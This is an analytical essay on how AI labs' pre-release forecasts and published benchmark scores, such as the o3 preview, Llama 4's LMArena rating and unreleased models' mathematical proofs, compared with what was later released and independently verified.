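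The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, can measure how little the executives could add to what the trend already showed. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores log₂ p if it happens, so the best possible score is 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider who knew only the trend gave a 0.9 chance that GPT-4 would look laughable within two years. If Lightcap had been completely certain and right, he would have beaten the outsider by −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Now suppose he had been certain of a gain of at least 15 points in one year on an index like Epoch's, and the outsider gave that a 0.1 chance. If right, he would have beaten the outsider by about 3.3 bits, over 20 times as much, but he would also have risked an obvious failure.

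The best models had improved slowly in the year before the executives spoke. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From March 2023 to April 2024, the highest score rose by only 1.4 points. Lightcap's claim was a better guide than extending that year's trend, which would have given a score of about 129 in May 2025. But Lightcap would very likely have said the same thing if the slowdown had been about to continue.

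### GPT-5 and the expectations around it

Much of the speculation in 2024 was about GPT-5. The Decoder reported that it might arrive by the middle of the year, and Windows Central said the autumn. At the time of the Fridman interview, OpenAI had said only that its next-generation model would come within a year. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly 17 months after the interview. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 in the meantime, but had not thought any of them deserved the name GPT-5.

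Those releases made the final step look small. GPT-5 is 24 points above the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index but only 3 points above o3, which paying customers had been able to use since April. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found the model roughly level with Google's and xAI's models on a set of PhD-level science questions. It did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on two tests of abstract puzzles, and its progress on advanced mathematics was in line with the trend.

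Altman's prediction about the "delta" held up better than the mood at the launch suggested. Epoch AI compared time horizons and found that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. The step to GPT-5 was 4.6 doublings and took about five months less than the step to GPT-4, which was 5.2 doublings. Epoch judged both steps consistent with the long-term trend. The comparison rests heavily on this one measure, because most tests on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score had become too easy by 2025. Still, Altman had named two models and a rough way to compare them, and he turned out to be roughly right. His prediction that progress would continue at about its earlier pace was also what the baseline implied.

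The launch went badly. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models with a router that chose which one answered each request. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI made it the only option in ChatGPT without warning, and that the router failed straight away. Many users also missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) describes complaints that the new model sounded like an "overworked secretary". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. About a week after the launch, Altman told reporters at a dinner, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," admitting mistakes in how OpenAI had introduced the model but not that the model was weak.

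### What Reddit users said about the releases

The best measurement of these reactions is *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), in which Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model sorted the posts by theme and labelled them as positive, neutral or negative about the AI system they mentioned. Its tone labels agreed reasonably well with those that three people gave to 150 posts. For each OpenAI release, the researchers compared the 46 days before it with the 46 days after.

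After GPT-5 came out, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. Disappointment that a model had not lived up to its hype grew by 8.8 points, complaints of declining performance by 9.3, and frustration about removed features by 6.8. Because users were angry about several things at once, the study can't show how they would have received GPT-5 if OpenAI had left GPT-4o in place.

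Users' mood is evidently a poor guide to a model's capability. The next release, GPT-5.1 in November 2025, scores 149.6 on Epoch's index, no higher than GPT-5, yet the share of positive posts rose by 3.1 points after its release and the share of negative posts fell by 4.3. Negative posts about OpenAI's models also rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the models improved greatly on tests.

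The study may be a better guide to broken promises, at least when a promise is specific. Its largest shift in any theme followed the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a week after Lightcap's panel, when posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points. OpenAI had demonstrated live voice conversation and a model that could see through a phone's camera, and users wanted to know why they couldn't have them yet. The share of negative posts barely changed, but people had noticed exactly what was missing, which they couldn't do with the "laughably bad" claim because it named no specific feature.

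Reddit users are probably more interested in technology than most customers, and they often post repeatedly. The researchers also sorted posts in batches and checked each post only against the themes found in its own batch, so the exact size of a theme's rise may depend partly on how they grouped the posts. The direction of the GPT-5 result is hard to doubt, since it matches the press reports and OpenAI's decision to restore the old model.

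### Did the executives know more?

Executives see test results months before anyone else, so their forecasts seem to deserve more weight than an outside optimist's. In this case, OpenAI's leaders probably did know something outsiders didn't. The company released its first reasoning models four months after Lightcap spoke, and its leaders may well have seen early results from them. Progress then sped up, as one would expect if those results were good.

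Their claims didn't depend on such results, however. Altman was as confident that GPT-6 would be a lot smarter than GPT-5 as he was about GPT-5, and he can't have seen test results for GPT-6 in the spring of 2024. He was relying on a general belief that models would keep improving, which outsiders could also hold. His prediction of an equal "delta" didn't imply faster progress either.

Altman made a similar claim at the dinner in August 2025. "We have better models," he told reporters, according to Roytburg, "and we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity." He said this just after a botched launch, when OpenAI had a lot to gain from being believed. The claim was very likely true, since a lab that is always training its next model almost always has something better than what it sells. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released that December, scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, 5 points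 above GPT-5. But an outsider would have expected a gain of about 5 points over those four months, based on the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch measured after reasoning models arrived.

Executives who have seen unusually strong results can name a test and a score before the model comes out, as OpenAI did when it previewed o3 in December 2024.

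## Scores published before release: o3 and Llama 4

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI showed test results for o3, a reasoning model that customers could not yet use, in a half-hour livestream. Safety researchers could apply to try it. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) recorded the scores as they appeared, along with Altman's plan to launch a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that". The full o3 came out on 16 April 2025. The organisations behind two of the tests then ran the released model themselves, and it scored well below the preview results.

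### What OpenAI showed, and what customers got

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles run by ARC Prize, a nonprofit. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models long did badly on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize ran the o3 preview on 100 unpublished puzzles, at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The best score for OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, was 32%.

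FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI. A typical one takes a specialist several hours. The answer is usually a large number or a complicated formula, so a program can check it and guessing rarely works. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said on the livestream that every model on the market scored below 2%. He said that o3, which OpenAI tested itself, got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a great deal of computation while answering.

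OpenAI also published a lower FrontierMath score, which Chen's remark left out. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that this lower score matched Epoch AI's later measurement. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, put the lower score at 10% or less and said Epoch AI did not know what the higher score meant.

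| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, tested by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (6 attempts), 87.5% (1,024 attempts) | 41% (low setting), 53% (medium setting) |
| FrontierMath | 10% or less, over 25% with heavy computing | about 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 87.7% | 82% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the released model's ARC-AGI-1 scores. At the medium setting, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, far below the preview's. At the high setting, o3 answered 37 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize refused to rank the result because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. The score the high setting would have achieved on all 100 puzzles is therefore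 unknown.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch AI's FrontierMath result to 18 April, two days after the release. o3's score dropped much less on the science test than on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *o3* lists 82% for the released model, compared with the 87.7% that OpenAI had shown. For o1, OpenAI reported 78% and Epoch AI 77%, so differences in how the two run the test probably explain only a little of o3's drop.

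### Where the gap could have come from

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI sold a different model from the one it had shown, as it confirmed to ARC Prize in April. The released o3 could read images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released model cheaper and faster, and that its test scores might differ as a result.

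Training on similar puzzles may also have helped the preview. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, which is meant for training but teaches a model what the puzzles look like. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on those puzzles. ARC Prize never tested a version of the preview without this training, so it could not say how much difference the training made.

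The preview used far more computing than a customer would get. By ARC Prize's count, o3 used 33.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) across the 100 puzzles when it made six attempts at each, and 5.7 billion when it made 1,024. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing went into more attempts, not longer ones. By ARC Prize's current price estimates, the first setting cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost about $5.

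More attempts help if the system can pick out a good answer. One common method is to take the answer that comes up most often. Suppose a model gets a puzzle right 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different. A vote among 1,024 attempts will almost always succeed. If the model instead gets the right answer 10% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, the vote will almost always fail. Extra attempts therefore help mainly on problems where the right answer is already the model's most common one.

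The preview's own scores give a rough estimate of how much the number of attempts mattered on ARC-AGI-1. Going from six attempts to 1,024, about 7.4 doublings, added 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting six attempts to one would lose about 4 points. Early doublings usually help more than later ones, so the true loss may be two or three times as large. Even then, much of the 23-point gap between 76% and 53% would come from the changes in the model and its training, and from any cut in the length of its reasoning on each attempt.

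Repeated attempts could explain more on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in an average run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, went from 27% to 49% over 16 runs. Gains of that size would cover the difference between 10% and 25%. But the higher scores are an upper limit on what voting could achieve, because they count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, while a user who doesn't know the answer still has to choose between the attempts.

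Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold, which is the software that lets a model run code and check its work. It may also have used different problems, 180 from an earlier version of the test, whereas Epoch AI used 290 from a later version.

If the later set included the earlier one, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems has solved 45. If it failed all 110 added problems, it would still score 45 out of 290, or about 16%, which is above 10%. Luck is an even weaker explanation. The standard error of the difference between 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290 is about 3.7 points, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors.

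Epoch AI's token limit may have lowered scores slightly. Its scaffold cut models off after about 100,000 tokens until November 2025, when Epoch raised the limit tenfold because models kept reaching it. A single run of GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the new one.

OpenAI changed the model, the training data and the computing budget together, and did not publish results for each change. Outsiders can rule out some explanations for the gap, but they cannot tell how much of it each remaining explanation accounts for.

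### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Another problem with the FrontierMath score emerged a month after the preview, when many of the mathematicians who had written the questions learned that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch AI described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

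Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was funding the test. It asked before announcing the test in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before the o3 preview. Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until people complained in January. It conceded that it should have told contributors more.

Access to the FrontierMath problems could have inflated o3's score in two ways. OpenAI could have trained o3 on them, although Epoch AI staff said the company had promised orally not to. It could also have run the test repeatedly during development and kept the changes that raised the score, which would favour methods that suit FrontierMath even if o3 never trained on the answers. There is no good evidence that OpenAI did either. But its rivals could not run the test in-house, and nobody else had reproduced the 25% score when OpenAI announced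 it.

Epoch AI has since tested a newer OpenAI model for signs of an unfair advantage. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of those whose solutions it did not. On a separate set of harder problems, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are evidence only against a large advantage, because with 53 problems in the smaller group, a 10-point advantage is hard to tell from chance. The model tested was also built long after o3.

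OpenAI graded its own model on FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-1, an outside body ran the test on puzzles it kept private, so there is little reason to doubt the 75.7%. The score still dropped to 53% because OpenAI released a different model from the one tested, which an outside evaluation can't prevent.

### Did the preview mislead?

The December preview was misleading as a description of the next product. OpenAI called both models o3, and a customer who signed up in April expecting the December scores would not have got them. But the company also published the lower FrontierMath score, and Chen mentioned the heavy computing. On the day of the preview, ARC Prize disclosed the number of attempts, the cost and the training on its puzzles, and warned that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. A careful reader could have worked out that customers would not get the top scores at ordinary prices in the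 spring, but had no way of knowing that the model itself would change.

The December preview was good evidence about where AI was going, and people who concluded from its scores that progress had sped up were right. The released o3 was still well ahead of o1 on ARC-AGI-1. On Epoch AI's broad index, it scored 6 points above o1 and ranked first among the 107 models listed at its release.

Released models also caught up with the preview, in under eight months on FrontierMath. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 27% at its high setting in a single run by Epoch AI. Epoch's 290 problems were a different set from the one OpenAI used for the preview's 25%, so the two scores are only roughly equivalent.

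Released models took longer to match the preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5 scored 66% according to Epoch AI, below even the preview's cheaper result. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that by December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed both preview scores with 90.5%, at $11.65 per puzzle. That is about 1/390 of the estimated cost of the 87.5% run. OpenAI had previewed roughly what a customer could buy a year later, which is useful to an outsider judging progress but much less useful to someone choosing a model for the following spring.

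### Llama 4: a model nobody received and a ranking nobody could reproduce

Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, eleven days before OpenAI released o3. It released two of them, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download and run. It also published scores for a third, Behemoth, which was still in training and had almost two trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta reported that Behemoth scored 95.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 73.7% on GPQA Diamond. It said the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

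Meta made Behemoth look stronger by leaving a newer Google model out of its comparison. That model, from that March, scores 84% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's listing, ten points above Meta's figure for Behemoth. Meta could fairly reply that it had compared Behemoth with other non-reasoning models, but customers choosing a model had no reason to care about that distinction.

Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. In July The New York Times reported that senior staff in Meta's new superintelligence group had discussed abandoning it. Behemoth was vaporware by the usual definition, although Meta had built a model. Its published scores may have been accurate, but no outsider ever tested the model to confirm them.

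Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. That placed Maverick second among all models. But Meta had entered an "experimental" chat version, which it described in the small print of its announcement as optimised for conversation. Within days, people who had downloaded the public Maverick noticed that it mostly didn't write the long, chatty answers full of emojis that the LMArena version did.

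LMArena published more than 2,000 of the paired answers so that people could see what voters had preferred. It said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised to please human voters, and changed its own rules. It then added the public version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd. BusinessGhana reported later that month that Meta had admitted promoting scores from a model that differed from the one it gave developers.

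Selection may also have raised Llama 4's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. As a hypothetical example, if all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each one's measured rating by about 10 points in either direction, the highest-rated one would look about 20 points better than it was, even without tuning for style. That is too small to explain a fall of 30 places, but it is a reason to distrust any score that a company picked from many private tests.

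The Maverick case looks worse than o3's. OpenAI's preview showed what its models would soon do for everyone, whereas Meta launched Maverick with a rating earned by a different variant, which was built for one kind of test and not available to the public. Because Meta let anyone download Maverick, the deception was easy to find. Meta did not release Behemoth, so outsiders had nothing to compare with its published scores, which caused far less of a scandal.

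### What a published score has to state

An outsider first needs to know the exact model and version, and whether customers will be able to use it under the same settings. Maverick's rating failed on this point alone, and so did the o3 preview, because OpenAI gave the name o3 to both the preview and the model it later released. A company that has not yet decided what it will sell can say so, and readers can then treat the score as evidence about research instead of as a product description.

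A reader also needs to know how many attempts the model made at each question, how the system chose between them, how much computing or money was spent on each question, which tools the model could use, and how many questions went unanswered. Released o3's 82% at the high setting would have looked very impressive to anyone who didn't know that it covered only 37 of 100 puzzles.

FrontierMath scores need to be reported with the version of the test. Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained errors. By June 2026, after an audit, it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board on the corrected test, although *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the ranking of models stayed similar. The same model could easily score 50% on the old version and 60% on the new.

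Scores also need dates, because companies revise them. When OpenAI launched its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the draft it sent to reporters gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize test, and the live announcement gave 99.99%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that figures for rival models also changed. In one comparison, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal.

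A lab that publishes a score before release should also state who ran the test, who paid for it, who had seen the questions, and whether the model had trained on similar ones. For the o3 preview, a usable statement would have fitted in two sentences: "75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, run by ARC Prize, with six attempts and about $26 of computing per puzzle, after training on most of the public puzzles. We may release a different model under this name." ARC Prize published nearly everything in the first sentence on the day of the announcement, but only OpenAI could have supplied the second.

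## Mathematical results from unreleased models

Mathematical proofs are the clearest verifiable disclosures AI labs have made, because checking them doesn't require access to the model. Between July 2025 and November 2026, unreleased models went from solving school competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

### Two gold-medal scores in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six new problems over two days, each requiring a written proof worth up to seven points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that one of its unreleased models had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

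OpenAI chose three former IMO medallists to mark its model's answers, and they had to agree on every score. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the competition's coordinators marked Google's answers by the same criteria as the students'. The choice of markers mattered because losing a single point would have dropped either model from gold to silver. However, OpenAI published its model's proofs, so anyone could mark them again.

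OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July. Google followed on Monday 21 July, and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said the organisers had given permission. For those two days, press coverage focused on OpenAI's result, which nobody had independently confirmed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted at the time.

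*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked without tools or internet access. Wei also said that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Google promised a version of its model to trusted testers first and then to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Those subscribers got Deep Think on 1 August, a faster variant that reached only bronze standard on the same problems in Google's own tests. The gold-medal version, which could take hours over a problem, went to a small group of mathematicians. As with o3, customers received a weaker model than the one announced.

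In November 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 for anyone to download and said the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest. Anyone who took the July announcements as a forecast of what people could use within half a year would have been about right.

### What Lean checks

Experts can mark an Olympiad answer quickly, but a research proof may take them months to check. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions, called axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

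For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number as even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. Given two even numbers, 2m and 2n, the proof uses the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), so m + n is the new k. The kernel checks that the rule exists and applies here. This check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many failed versions came before it.

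The kernel does not check whether the definitions mean what a reader would expect. If the definition of an even number as 2k allowed k to be a fraction, every whole number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. So someone has to read the definitions and the final statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

Lean proofs can considerably reduce the amount people have to check. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the files listed twelve main statements, so readers could check those instead of 249 pages to see what the model had proved. At the time, the files described the statements only as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

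### OpenAI's 372 results

OpenAI then announced that it had many more results, without giving details. It had helped to assemble a group of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which asked the profession how a lab should publish such work and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that labs publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost of each result. It also recommends that they disclose how they chose the problems and how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve.

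On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results and warned that some might contain errors (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

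The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a Lean version. But when Aaronson wrote about the 372 results in *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day, almost no human had understood any of them.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result needed about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer product. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost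 of that computing at $100 to $1,000. They also found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders could not check whether the other prompts contained hints.

### Ten solved out of 12, or out of 10,000

OpenAI also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Without that number, outsiders could have learned very little about the model's reliability from its 372 successes.

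Suppose a lab publishes ten correct proofs of open problems. If the lab tried its model on 12 problems, the model solved 83% of them, and a mathematician with a similar problem has good reason to want access. If the lab tried it on 10,000, the model solved 0.1%, and the same mathematician will almost certainly be disappointed. The ten proofs could be identical in both cases. The table compares these invented cases with two real ones, assuming that each attempt costs $500 whether or not it succeeds.

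| Problems tried | Solved | Success rate | Expected successes on 20 similar problems | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (invented) | 10 | 83% | about 17 | $600 |
| 500 (August 2026, rumoured) | 10 | 2% | 0.4 | $25,000 |
| About 4,000 (October 2026) | 372 | 9% | about 2 | about $5,400 |
| 10,000 (invented) | 10 | 0.1% | 0.02 | $500,000 |

The August figure of 500 is weak evidence because it comes from a rumour among San Francisco mathematicians that theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on Mastodon. The October row counts partial results as successes. The rate would be about 6% if it counted only full solutions, and about 4% if it counted only results with a complete Lean proof.

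A 9% success rate on problems that experts had failed to solve is still extraordinary, but Leech and colleagues noticed that it is far below the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier. The two figures may refer to different lists of problems or different definitions of success. Outsiders could not have known this from the earlier figure alone.

A lab can also raise its success rate by choosing easy problems, and the total of 4,000 does not rule that out. But Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs among a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18% of the list, twice the overall rate, so the model did not succeed only on obscure questions. This is some evidence that the lab did not just choose easy problems, but AI systems drew up the list, and important problems are not always hard.

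Reporting only the successes is less misleading for formally checked proofs than for test scores. Meta could test 27 private variants of Llama 4 on LMArena and benefit from the luck of the best one, but no number of attempts will get the proof checker Lean to accept a proof of a false theorem, unless Lean itself has a flaw. Readers can trust a checked proof without knowing about the failed attempts, which matter only for judging how the model would do on new problems.

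Lean also makes repeated attempts at the same problem more useful. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95% chance of at least one proof, and Lean will identify it. The o3 preview had no such checker for its puzzles. Most work that customers pay for, such as writing a contract or planning a project, also lacks a reliable way to find the one good answer among 300.

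Choosing the problems before the model tries them is a good remedy for selective reporting. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget, and every failure counts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes giving released models four attempts at each of a separate set of open problems, with up to a million output tokens per attempt.

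### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, so if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved it every year and that almost all of them are wrong.

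On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Nobody could read that much code in a day, yet by the next day the Lean community had certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria and explains how the proof met each of them:

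1. The statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
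4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, which deals with the worry that a flaw in Lean's logic had let an error through.

The Riemann proof met the first criterion much more clearly than OpenAI's October results did. The statement was in the library before the proof existed, so Anthropic could not have worded it to suit the proof.

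Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A hidden extra assumption would have appeared among those axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on. The checks also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

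Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, but he published his scripts so that others could repeat the work. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) checked the proof separately.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. Rubinstein found that it proved the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. The original length was therefore a poor measure of the reasoning the theorem needed.

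People took longer to understand the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide to it was 265 pages long but still relied on the Lean code for thirteen hypotheses it left unproved.

### What a correct proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, so outsiders still have to rely largely on the company and its staff for the claim that an unreleased model did most of the work. In Alpöge's case the claim is easy to believe, because no human is known to have been close to a proof. But he described guiding the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, and nobody can tell from the Lean code how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner.

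People can guide a model in ways that are easy to overlook. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of research questions whose authors had kept their own solutions private. OpenAI described "limited human supervision", but its staff had suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, passed on expert feedback, and picked the best of a few attempts by hand for some problems. OpenAI was frank about this help, which readers could not have detected from the answers. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label to its *Open Problems*, which had previously sorted solved problems into those solved by AI alone and those solved by humans. The new label covers cases where people directed the model but would probably have failed without it.

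A proof also does not show where its ideas came from. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, relays a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for a year, partly with OpenAI's programming tool Codex, before OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had a proof. He worried that OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions. Resolving that question would require OpenAI's training records, since Lean can only confirm the theorem.

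When a second lab gets the same result, it is less likely that the first depended on one exceptional employee or a single lucky run. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of calculation with additions and multiplications. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that computing a quantity called the permanent of an n × n matrix takes more steps than any polynomial in n allows. Anthropic proved a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) steps, and OpenAI proved a slightly weaker one of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Both labs evidently had systems capable of this kind of work, although OpenAI released its proof later that day and may have hurried because of Anthropic's.

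Customers mostly want to know about tasks other than mathematics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would produce a great proof with probability 0.9 if its next model were a large leap in office work, and with probability 0.5 if it were not. An outsider who initially gave such a leap a probability of 0.3 should raise it to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44. That increase is larger than the one from a boast in the earlier example (to 0.32), but much smaller than the one from an outside test of the ability in question (to 0.77).

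OpenAI's Olympiad model may represent a larger change, because its team used general-purpose training methods instead of specialised mathematical tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Such methods could also help with other work. The model also indicated that it could not solve problem six, and recognising such limits would be valuable in almost any field.

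The October results are a reason for caution, because the model solved a problem that complexity theorists had failed to solve but explained the solution worse than a competent graduate student would have. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, read the paper containing the proof on the night it came out. In messages that Aaronson published, she called it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it invoked earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply.

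## Early withheld models: GPT-2 and the first Claude

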